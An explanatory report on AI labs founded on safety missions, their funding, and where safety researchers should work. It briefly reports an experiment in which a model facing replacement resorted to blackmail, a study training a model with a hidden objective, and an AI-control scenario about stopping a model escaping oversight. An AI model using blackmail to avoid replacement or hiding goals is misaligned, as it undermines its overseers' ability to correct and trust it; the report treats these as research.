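# AI Labs Founded on Safety Missions: Organisation, Funding and the Movement of Researchers

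## The labs, their founders and the dispute

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. Some frontier labs were founded by researchers who lost faith in the leaders of another lab and left to set up a competitor that they said would build the same technology more safely. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic this way in 2021, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded the much smaller Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each departure takes people and know-how out of one company and adds another to the competition to build powerful AI, so people who worry about AI disagree about whether these departures help.

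Frontier labs do roughly two kinds of work. Capabilities research is meant to make models more able, for example through a better training method or cleaner data. Safety work is meant to prevent, detect or measure harm. A safety specialist might test whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, or examine a model's inner workings to find out why it gave a particular answer (a field called mechanistic interpretability). The two kinds of work overlap. Researchers at Anthropic devised constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, and a model that follows its principles reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Any count of a company's "safety researchers" therefore depends on how the person counting defines safety work.

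### From DeepMind to Safe Superintelligence

DeepMind, the first of these labs, is a research firm that Demis Hassabis and two partners founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Its success was probably one of the major reasons for the founding of OpenAI, according to a Tom's Hardware article about emails that came out in court. The emails support that. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The competition for researchers began at once. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that Altman heard DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at the new organisation "to try to kill it".

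OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and Sutskever, a deep-learning specialist from Google, as research director. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) gave its goal as to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity", without any need to earn a return. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the text on the day of the launch, including the founders' wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording a day later. By June 2026 the sentence on OpenAI's website ended at "as possible", without "safely", though the change may be only a copy-edit.

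According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), OpenAI's founders decided they needed a for-profit entity to attract top talent and raise large sums. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and Musk left the board in 2018.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, came to OpenAI from Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups. He became vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, predecessors of the models behind ChatGPT. He and six colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's legal purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors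 must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its board.

Amodei has explained the departure from OpenAI more than once, and his emphasis has shifted. In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that his group had been among the first to see how steadily models improved with more computation and data, and that OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed. They disagreed about how much care the technology needed: "we didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". In June 2026 he was blunter with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, in *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman*. He said there had been disagreements over safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave".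 The deciding reason was distrust, because he had come to feel that the people in charge were dishonest and did not hold the values they professed. The Decoder reports a similar account from him, which adds that leading the GPT-3 project had not given him the final say on governance, safety studies or releases.

Amodei's account comes from one of seven founders, at least four years after the event, and concerns a company he now competes with. It is still better evidence than what other people say on the founders' behalf. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the group thought OpenAI's leaders too careless about safety and too untrustworthy to control such a powerful technology, which fits Amodei's account. Some also said that personal conflict between Amodei and Altman played a role, which is hearsay, though not very surprising. In all these accounts,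 the founders wanted to keep building more powerful models, but under managers they trusted.

Safe Superintelligence has a narrower plan. Sutskever launched it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, whom Hetzner (2024) describes as a former AI executive at Apple. Gross has since left for Meta. On its website, the company commits itself to "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (AI that is smarter than humans), with no other products before it. It plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while its safety "always remains ahead", but it gives no measure of being ahead, so nobody outside could tell whether it had kept the promise. Anthropic's commitment to "responsible development" and OpenAI's to benefiting "humanity" are also too vague to check, so all three missions state what the labs intend but reveal little about how they act.

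Sutskever's reasons for leaving OpenAI are harder to establish. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against the company, that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" for the board. He compiled it in a 52-page document, and he thought Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AI. This explains his vote to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but not his own exit six months later, by which time he had expressed regret and voted to bring Altman back. He may still have distrusted Altman, but that is a guess. His testimony about the dismissal carries some weight because damaging OpenAI could reduce the value of his stake, which he put at about $7 billion, though he also runs a competitor.

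He also confirmed that OpenAI's remaining directors met Anthropic during those days to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI.

### Which companies count as safety-founded

In this report, a safety-founded lab is a company started by people who left another frontier lab, with a stated AI safety mission and the aim of building advanced AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a safety mission and a founder who worked at OpenAI, but it does not aim to build advanced AI, so it is an outside evaluator. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence both meet the definition, although one of Safe Superintelligence's three founders had worked at Apple rather than at a frontier lab.

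OpenAI partly resembles the later companies. Its founders wrote in 2015 that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly", and Sutskever had come from Google. But Altman came from Y Combinator and Greg Brockman, the first chief technology officer, from the payments company Stripe. As a group, they had not left a frontier lab over its conduct. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI began with claims that it would build AI in just the way his own group wanted, which is a reason for caution in judging the later companies by their founding statements.

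xAI is the most arguable case. Musk launched it in 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board, and drew its first researchers largely from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone in the business, and has argued that an AI devoted to curiosity and truth would have reason to keep humanity around. Yet the purpose he gave the company, which is now part of SpaceX, was to understand the universe. Safety came in as an expected by-product of that pursuit, and on that ground xAI fails.

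Thinking Machines Lab more clearly falls outside the category of labs founded on a safety mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started it in 2025 with several former colleagues, four of whom have since left. It meets the criterion for origin, and it builds advanced AI. At its launch, however, it described its purpose as making AI systems better understood, easier to customise and more capable. It listed safety among the other things it would attend to, which nearly every AI company promises.

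Most of the start-ups that former DeepMind researchers launched in 2026 do not seem to have come from a dispute over safety. David Silver, long a leading figure in DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), left to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company's public case is that systems which learn from their own experience will go further than systems which learn from human text. This is a technical argument, and a researcher can believe it without disagreeing with a former employer over safety. The founders of most breakaways seem to want a different research direction, control, or a larger share of the proceeds.

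The test is based on what a lab's founders said at the start, because they used those statements to recruit people who might otherwise have refused to work on advanced AI. The result does not show whether a lab is careful or reckless.

### Why money and people matter so much

Amodei's group at OpenAI noticed the pattern now called scaling laws, in which models get better at cognitive tasks of every kind as a fairly simple training method is given more computation and data. When the group first measured the trend, training a model cost $1,000 or $10,000, about the size of an academic grant. Amodei told the Council that by early 2025 the industry was moving through costs of hundreds of millions and billions of dollars towards $10 billion.

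He also said that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, thanks to better algorithms, while companies' spending was rising about tenfold. These are one executive's round numbers from early 2025, but they show how the competition works. After a year, a lab with a flat budget could train as if it had four times the computing power, while a lab that kept up with everyone else's spending could train as if it had forty times (10 × 4). At that pace, a careful company with a modest budget falls behind the frontier in a year or two.

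Emails that OpenAI later published in its dispute with Musk, quoted by Fortune (2024), suggest that he saw early how much money OpenAI would need. When Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million at the outset, Musk wanted a far larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and he later wrote that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The sums are now much larger. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used the same filing to put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The figures probably differ because leases are only one kind of commitment. On either figure, a company that wants to study the most capable models by building them has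 to sell a great deal or find investors willing to wait.

Buying chips does not give a lab the knowledge of how to use them, which perhaps a few thousand people worldwide have. The fourfold yearly saving that Amodei described comes from that knowledge. On his figures, a team that takes a year's worth of such methods to a competitor gives it the equivalent of a fourfold larger budget. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the frontier labs as a tightly connected ecosystem in which the companies invest in one another, buy one another's services and hire from the same small pool. Within one month of 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic.

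Safety specialists are a small part of that pool. To do their work, they need computing power for experiments, access to unreleased models, and enough authority inside the company to delay a release. A company's safety capacity consists of the specialists and these three things, so a company can hire a well-known safety researcher and still have very little safety capacity.

### Where safety researchers should work

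There are three broad views on where safety researchers should work. Some people think they should gather in the most careful lab, where they can work on the best models with colleagues who share their worries, and where commercial success might push other companies to copy the lab's precautions. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan this was a "race to the top on safety". Others think safety researchers should spread across companies, because the harm may well come from a less careful lab, and because one more specialist may achieve more on a team of five than on a team of several hundred. Still others think they should work outside the labs, in universities, governments or evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Some who hold this last view regard the careful lab as part of the danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows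 consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Much of the disagreement is about matters of fact. These include whether a legal structure can hold a company to its mission when doing so costs money, whether investors change what its leaders are willing to do, and whether a safety-minded competitor makes its rivals more careful or only makes them hurry. They also include what draws safety specialists to a lab and keeps them there, how unevenly capacity for safety work is spread today, and whether that capacity moves with specialists when they leave or others fill the gap. People also disagree about how much anyone outside the labs can find out or prevent.

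## The case for gathering safety researchers in the most careful lab

People who want safety specialists to gather in one lab start from the belief that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful people build it. Anthropic states this belief in the document it uses to shape the character of its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", companies that put safety first should be among those building the strongest models, because otherwise only less careful developers would be at the frontier.

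The case for joining the most careful lab depends on the bet and four more claims: safety research needs the strongest models; a leading lab can set norms for its industry and inform lawmakers; a lead gives a lab room to slow down; and safety specialists who work inside a lab influence its decisions. Someone who accepts the bet and these claims, and who thinks one lab is clearly more careful than the others, has good reason to work there.

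### Why Anthropic competes

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and joined Anthropic in 2025, argues that powerful AI is coming anyway. He made the case that July in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks too many of the companies competing to build AI do not want to slow down, because some do not believe in the risks and others may not mind them. He therefore rejects the view, held by many people who worry about AI, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which every company would prefer to go slowly but hurries for fear of the others. On that view, a company that joins the race is part of the problem. If Anthropic withdrew, Karnofsky expects that these competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to hire people who want to win. Even if everyone who shares his worries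 stayed away from AI companies, he would expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down".

That is a guess, and Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, since his wife co-founded the company and is its president. He also concedes that the slowdown would come from losing people who do capabilities research for the sake of safety, so by his own account they speed the field up a little. How much they speed it up probably depends on how well their company is doing. In the interview, Anthropic was described as one of "maybe five top players". By September 2026, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was "currently winning that AI race". The claim that Anthropic's absence would change little is harder to believe if it is the leader than if it is one of five contenders.

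Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four specific reasons for wanting the strongest models. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as constitutional AI, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow, because they want it to work on future models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the evidence to convince the world will probably have to come from them. Anthropic admitted that this forced a "difficult trade-off", because such research could hasten the use of dangerous technology. *The Checklist*, by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, accordingly treats a shortage of computing power or a botched training run as a threat to the company's safety work.

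These reasons are plausible, but they do not fit easily with what Amodei has written since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to study their alignment (whether an AI pursues the aims its makers intend) would, he wrote, have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". If so, Anthropic's early years at the frontier produced less safety research than the company's 2023 statement suggests, and mainly put it in position for the more instructive models that came later.

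In the same essay, Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Where such access works, specialists can study the strongest models without working for the company that trains them.

Anthropic also competes in order to influence other labs. Karnofsky hopes that it can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt, and try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in it. This is his own impression as a recruiter, and the rivals' conduct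 would be better evidence. If he is right, safety specialists have a reason to choose the careful lab apart from the work they would do there, because their choice can make its rivals more interested in responsible practices. Amodei adds that the method works better for the company in front, and admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Some of Anthropic's researchers have designed experiments with lawmakers in mind. In one well-known test, a model facing replacement at a fictional company resorted to blackmail. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to reach people who had never thought about the risk. An experiment designed to be vivid may still be sound, but a legislator would do well to ask someone outside Anthropic how much of the result came from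 the set-up.

### Carlsmith's reasons and doubts

Joe Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, joined Anthropic, as this view recommends, and published his doubts along with his reasons. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design Claude's constitution after nearly seven years at the foundation, where he wrote about the risks of advanced AI. He wanted to improve the document and to see at first hand how a frontier lab works, after years of writing about such labs from outside.

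Carlsmith raises an objection to his own project. Most of the risk of an AI turning on humanity seems to come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions do not help with those. He gives this some weight, but replies that a model could also do terrible harm while obeying, just as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for, and that much behaviour falls between obedience and defiance. He also expects that what the instructions say will affect how well a company can get a model to follow them. He thinks the work suits him unusually well too, though that is a reason only for him to do it.

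He is generally more guarded than Karnofsky about safety-minded people working at AI companies. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier lab can do things that others cannot, such as studying frightening behaviour in its own models and publishing the results, or supporting regulation with its influence. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he notes that this comparison has to account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he is less sure of the answer than he would like to be.

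He also does not think the question settles where a person should work. He argues that a new employee by default strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one is usually harmful, but that the employee's own work can outweigh this. He knows people who do safety work at companies he considers worse than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there. This weakens the case for gathering safety researchers in one lab, because a person who can do good at a worse company has less need to join the best one.

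Carlsmith also addresses the complaint that Anthropic already has too large a share of the people who work on AI safety. He calls this "a real concern", citing groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company and the danger of relying so heavily on one institution, and he allows that some of these people might be more useful elsewhere. He answers that his own kind of work is notably better done at Anthropic, and that having many like-minded colleagues brings some benefits. Beyond that, he says he is "mostly just biting the bullet", accepting that his move adds to the problem.

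He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in that. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them to try. He cites some evidence that early investors understood Anthropic to have promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. He also mentions complaints that it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy (its published rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangers), and criticises its secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since abandoned.

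He is wary of any story in which Anthropic does good at a heavy cost to its business. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Carlsmith negotiated the right to publish freely on subjects other than his work at Anthropic, and said he would treat the loss of his public voice as a strong reason to leave. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he would accept shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and said he would take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom. Another Anthropic employee replied that shares hardly affected his own judgement, and that his social and professional surroundings distorted it far more. Readers may doubt that shares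 had so little effect, but if the employee is right about surroundings, gathering people who already agree with one another distorts their judgement further.

Carlsmith got the influence he sought. Askell and colleagues credit him with "significant parts of many sections" of the published constitution and a core role in revising it. Because the constitution guides Claude's training, his writing influences the model directly, unlike an outside critic's. His case shows that a safety-minded employee can shape a product, but not whether such employees can stop one, which would be a much greater sacrifice for the company.

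### What specialists gain from working together

When the security researcher Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, he described what he expected to gain from such colleagues. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that DeepMind's leaders had made it steadily harder to publish research on the flaws of AI models, and that he had published his only by forcing it through. He considered founding a non-profit or applying for a university post. He chose a company that trains large models because he could influence their design before release, and because he thought he was better at technical work than at advising others. This choice was also the easiest to reverse.

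Before he accepted, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the founders to junior researchers. They all told him they wanted to improve the safety of the whole field. They also seemed to agree with him that a company may keep its methods for building better models to itself but should publish what it learns about safety. Researchers in such a group can put effort into their research that they would otherwise spend getting permission to do it.

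His account is good evidence of why a specialist would want to move, but he wrote it before he started, so it is not evidence that the group lived up to his hopes. He admitted that he had received assurances others might not get, planned to reconsider after a year, and advised readers never to trust a company completely.

Some research also requires a large group. In an Anthropic study called an auditing game, one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams tried to uncover it. Such a study needs several skilled teams and a specially trained model, which colleagues can then use to test their own methods. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also advertises a fellowship in safety research, which a lab can run only if it has enough experienced people to supervise the fellows. However, researchers elsewhere can get some of these benefits without joining Anthropic, because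 the blog also announces an open copy of the auditing-game model.

A group should also have more influence in internal arguments than a single researcher. Managers can easily overrule or sideline one worried specialist, but they would find it hard to do without fifty. This is common sense about workplaces, and there is little direct evidence for it at Anthropic. The employee who discussed his shares with Carlsmith mentioned that he argues inside the company for things that would cost it money, but did not say how often he wins. Fortune (2026) reported in September that one of his colleagues had resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with lives. Even where the group does have influence, each new recruit probably adds less to it than the one before.

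### One leader or an even race

In June 2026 Andreas Kirsch, then at Google DeepMind, argued that strong researchers should join Anthropic because having one well-governed lab in the lead is safer than an even race. A lab gets ahead by having the best researchers of every kind, so his advice applies to people who would work on making Claude more capable as well as to safety specialists.

In a hypothetical race between three level labs, one that stops for two months to test a worrying model falls two months behind, so each has a strong reason not to stop. A lab that is six months ahead can stop for two months and still lead by four, but it can keep pausing only until it has used up its lead. If it gained that lead by speeding up progress at the frontier, the most dangerous models arrive earlier than they otherwise would, and the pause may only make up for the time lost.

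By its own account in 2023, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. It began to release Claude only when the gap between its model and the best public ones had shrunk. Carlsmith takes this sort of restraint as a sign that the company's early reluctance to push the frontier was genuine, and it probably was. But holding Claude back did not slow the rest of the field, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

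Anthropic now says much the same about pausing alone. In June 2026 it argued, according to Quartz (2026), that a pause by a single lab would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation that is needed. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the company's accompanying statement that it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow" or temporarily pause. Similarly, under Amodei's plan of September 2026, Anthropic can let evaluators in by itself, but it needs other companies, and in some cases governments, before it can limit the pace.

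So the company that Kirsch wanted researchers to join does not believe that its present lead lets it slow the field alone. His argument could still hold for either of two reasons. The lead may be too small, in which case more strong researchers would enlarge it, though nobody knows how large it would have to be. Or a lead may be valuable for bargaining, since rivals and governments have to listen to the leading company. There is a little evidence for the second reason, as Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. However, their responses did not commit them to anything, and Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself at all.

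### If the lab falls behind or becomes less careful

All five claims are at least partly claims of fact. Evidence could show that small models teach researchers enough, that rivals ignore Anthropic's example, or that managers overrule their safety staff when it matters. But evidence cannot settle how much extra speed is worth accepting in return for influence over the outcome.

Part of the case would still hold if Anthropic lost its lead. A lab in third place can still study very capable models, and its specialists can still influence what it releases. Amodei maintains that its example would still influence competitors, though less strongly. But a lab that is behind has no lead to use for a pause, and if another well-governed lab had taken Anthropic's place, Kirsch's argument would favour that lab instead.

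The damage would be greater if Anthropic kept its lead and stopped being the most careful lab. Its researchers would still have the best models to study, but its lead would be a danger, and competitors could point to its conduct to excuse their own. The reputations of the specialists who had gathered there would give it credibility, and the other companies would have fewer people able to do better.

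The argument then depends on whether those specialists would notice a problem in time and be willing to act. In 2023 Anthropic said that if safety proved to be an unsolvable problem, its role would be to "sound the alarm", but it warned that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot". Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, urges Anthropic's employees to ask themselves whether their leaders would keep a promise to them if doing so meant falling behind. Carlsmith's essay names no conditions that would make it right for Anthropic to drop out, and one of his readers asked him what they would be.

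## The case for spreading safety researchers across companies

Mark Xu, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, thinks too many safety researchers join Anthropic and too few join Google DeepMind. He wrote the short post *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* around the time of California's 2024 fight over SB 1047, an AI safety bill. His main reason is that DeepMind may well build the most capable models, because it has many talented people and owns many computers. Anthropic rents its computers, and Xu worried that Amazon or another supplier might start a rival AI effort and stop renting out most of its machines. If DeepMind does build the most capable models, it will need a strong safety team, however good Anthropic's is.

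This reason is weaker now that Anthropic has huge computing commitments and appears to lead the race. But the lead can change, so a researcher who takes a job for several years cannot be sure which lab will be ahead by the end of that time.

Xu's point about comfort has held up better. He argued that Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for safety researchers to work, so people may go there even when they would do more good at DeepMind. He had also heard that many researchers join Anthropic without considering DeepMind, though he said he had no first-hand evidence. Some may have chosen Anthropic for its location, but DeepMind had just started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, which removed that reason.

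Researchers may also be more productive in a workplace they find pleasant. Xu concedes that safety work at DeepMind involves more politics and bureaucracy, and *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports second-hand that some safety researchers there have more trouble getting resources. Xu thinks these obstacles matter most if a researcher does good mainly through the research itself, which he finds possible but "not that plausible". If he is right, researchers do good mainly through their effect on the company.

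Xu thinks choosing between the two labs matters less than choosing between a lab and an outside organisation. He warns that after an AI disaster the public might see lab employees as tainted, much as climate campaigners might see someone who joined an oil company to cut its emissions. One reader replied that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes had all moved from frontier labs to senior safety posts in non-profits or government. Xu answered that he meant a future loss of reputation. That risk applies to both labs, so it has little effect on how researchers should divide themselves between them.

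### What Xu's readers answered

Several readers defended the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic. One guessed that it gives each researcher substantially more computing power, and added that DeepMind is much larger and more bureaucratic, so a newcomer would find it harder to influence. Another, who had spent tens of hours studying how both companies make decisions, thought that Anthropic's safety culture was not yet good enough but could become so, whereas DeepMind was "too intractably far gone". This reader wanted the world to have at least one good lab, but found it hard to say why. A third replied that published safety research is useful wherever it comes from.

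In DeepMind's favour, one reader pointed out that Hassabis had supported an international research body for AI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that DeepMind's governance team had written about cooperation between countries. The reader conceded that Google makes the final decisions.

Two members of DeepMind's safety teams also answered Xu, welcoming the post and inviting readers to join them. One added that every such lab needs a good safety team. The team makes a fuller case in its recruitment notice, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*. The team says it is small but sets the approach to advanced AI for all of Google, whose actions typically affect policy more than the same actions by a smaller lab. It also says a new hire should expect to make a significant difference because people are "by far our biggest resource bottleneck". One more person could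 matter on a small team with company-wide responsibilities, although recruiters tend to say such things.

By December 2025, DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary of his interview with Rohin Shah, who heads DeepMind's safety and alignment team. This limits what Xu's advice can achieve. If DeepMind has a fixed number of jobs, a researcher who takes one displaces another applicant and adds only the difference in ability between them. Shah also told Wiblin that his team had plenty of ideas and mainly needed people who could get obvious improvements into Google's products. A strong software engineer might therefore add more there than a researcher with an original theory.

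### A worked example

In a post about two kinds of safety research, Xu argued that people should move from one to the other until an extra unit of work on either reduces the chance of catastrophe by the same amount. The same rule can guide a choice between labs. Because it depends on the difference one more person makes, the next recruit can sometimes do more good at the lab with the weaker safety team.

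Suppose that a lab's benefit from *n* safety staff is *p* × log(*n*), where *p* is the chance that its models prove decisive. Each doubling of the team then adds the same benefit, so growing from 10 people to 20 is worth as much as growing from 100 to 200. One more person adds about *p*/*n*. As a purely illustrative example, if one lab has 150 safety staff, another has 30, and *p* is the same for both, the next person adds about *p*/150 at the first and *p*/30 at the second, which is five times as much.

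This result would reverse if the larger lab were more than five times as likely to build the decisive models. A fivefold advantage in influence over the company's decisions would cancel the difference, if influence multiplies the value of each person's work. A fivefold advantage in computing power per researcher would also cancel it, but only if output grows in proportion to computing power. If output grows with the square root of computing power, the larger lab would need 25 times as much per researcher.

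Several smaller advantages can have the same effect, because they multiply. A lab that is twice as likely to build the decisive models, and whose specialists have twice the influence and 1.3 times the output, has an overall advantage of 5.2 (2 × 2 × 1.3). On this formula, staff should be divided in proportion to each lab's overall advantage, so a split of 150 to 30 is right if the larger lab's advantage is exactly five. Someone who believes Anthropic's advantage is 5.2 should therefore join the team of 150. If neither lab has an advantage, each should have 90.

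A minimum useful team size could also change the answer. If a team achieves nothing until it has 40 members, the 31st person at the smaller lab adds nothing, so a researcher acting alone should join the larger one. Ten researchers moving together would do far more good at the smaller lab, but none of them has a reason to go first. A minimum of 20 would make no difference, because the smaller team already exceeds it.

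The returns may not be logarithmic. One of Xu's critics suggested that gathering strong researchers in one place brings compounding returns, since they learn from one another and criticise one another's work. If the benefit grew with the square root of the team's size, the smaller team's fivefold advantage would shrink to about 2.2, and if it grew in proportion to size, the advantage would vanish. If returns compounded, the next person should join the larger team. Nobody has measured which curve is most accurate. Some projects, such as Anthropic's auditing game, work better with a large group, but a lab can run them without assigning every new recruit to them.

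Another reader thought the answer depended on whether safety at a lab is an O-ring process or a Swiss-cheese process. In an O-ring process, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, one weak part ruins the whole. Suppose a lab must get ten things right, and a new specialist raises the chance of getting one of them right from 50 to 90 per cent. If the other nine each have a 90 per cent chance, the lab's overall chance of success rises by about 15 percentage points. If they each have a 50 per cent chance, it rises by less than a tenth of a point. So a good specialist adds most at a lab where the other work is also done well. In a Swiss-cheese process, each safeguard has holes, but any one safeguard may stop an accident, so an extra one adds most where there are few.

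Real labs probably have some of both. Across the industry, though, the O-ring comparison favours spreading safety researchers across labs, because a disaster at one careless lab could harm everyone, even if the others are careful.

### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris considers how much ten employees who take seriously the danger of a model pursuing its own goals could do at a company whose leaders pay it only lip service. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies AI control, meaning safeguards intended to hold even if a model tries to get round them. The ten employees he imagines have little political capital, but staff at the company can largely choose their own projects, and the ten can carry on as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them.

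Their safeguards must therefore use few resources and not make anyone else's job harder, or colleagues will have the safeguards removed. Shlegeris thinks the ten could still gather evidence of danger, make it harder for a model to escape the company's control, and do some alignment research. He sometimes imagines them with 3 per cent of the company's computing power. People outside the company could help by developing techniques that a small team can install. If several other companies are as advanced as the careless one, he would have the ten concentrate on preventing a disaster there and leave research that benefits the whole field to people at better labs. He concludes that having ten such people at the company is much better than having none.

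The worked example supports him if the formula is changed to *p* × log(*n* + 1). Without the change, it doesn't work for a company with no safety staff, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With it, ten people at such a company add about 37 times as much as ten more people on the careful lab's team of 150, if everything else is equal. Everything else is plainly not equal, but the ten could be only a twentieth as effective as they would be at the careful lab and still do more good.

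Some of Shlegeris's readers doubted that ten people would manage even that. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, Shah objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" a safety team can do without making someone's work harder. Ten people would be 1 per cent of a company's 1,000 researchers, but he expected them to get perhaps 0.3 per cent of the computing power, because the company would value their work less than other people's. He thought this was enough for some useful work. He could also imagine them reviewing what models had already done inside the company, which would disrupt few colleagues. But he expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, and a defender of the scenario agreed that some of them would need unusual drive and political skill. Another critic thought 3 per cent of computing power was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment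 team and then withheld.

Shah's objection deserves weight because he runs a safety team inside a very large company, though one reader thought he was generalising too much from Google. He told Wiblin that a model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, and that a change made for safety can unexpectedly interfere with others. He said DeepMind does care about safety but can make only a few such changes at a time, so outsiders should treat AI companies as "apathetic". Filters outside the model are much easier to change than the model itself. The ten could therefore probably work on filters and monitoring, but they would struggle to change how the company trains its models, and Shlegeris's scenario doesn't give them the power to delay a release.

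The ten researchers might not even learn what needs fixing. Readers pointed out that information spreads poorly in a large company, that managers might stop hiring people who keep warning about this danger, and that a small trusted group might end up running the most advanced project in secret. Publishing evidence of risk is one of the most useful things the ten could do, but the company could forbid it.

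A more serious worry is that safety specialists would do harm by making the company look responsible. In *Don't just aim for Frontier Labs*, Emile Delcourt (2026) cites a warning by Bilal Chughtai that labs may use their researchers' work for "safety-washing". If a company satisfies a regulator by pointing to its safety team, the team may have made the public less safe. The harm probably depends on who the specialists are. A famous researcher with no staff or authority lends a company much more respectability than ten unknown engineers who maintain a monitoring system. A specialist who keeps the right to criticise the company in public protects it less from scrutiny.

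The company may also change the specialists. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggests that people overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. This is a greater concern for ten specialists among a thousand sceptical colleagues than for most people.

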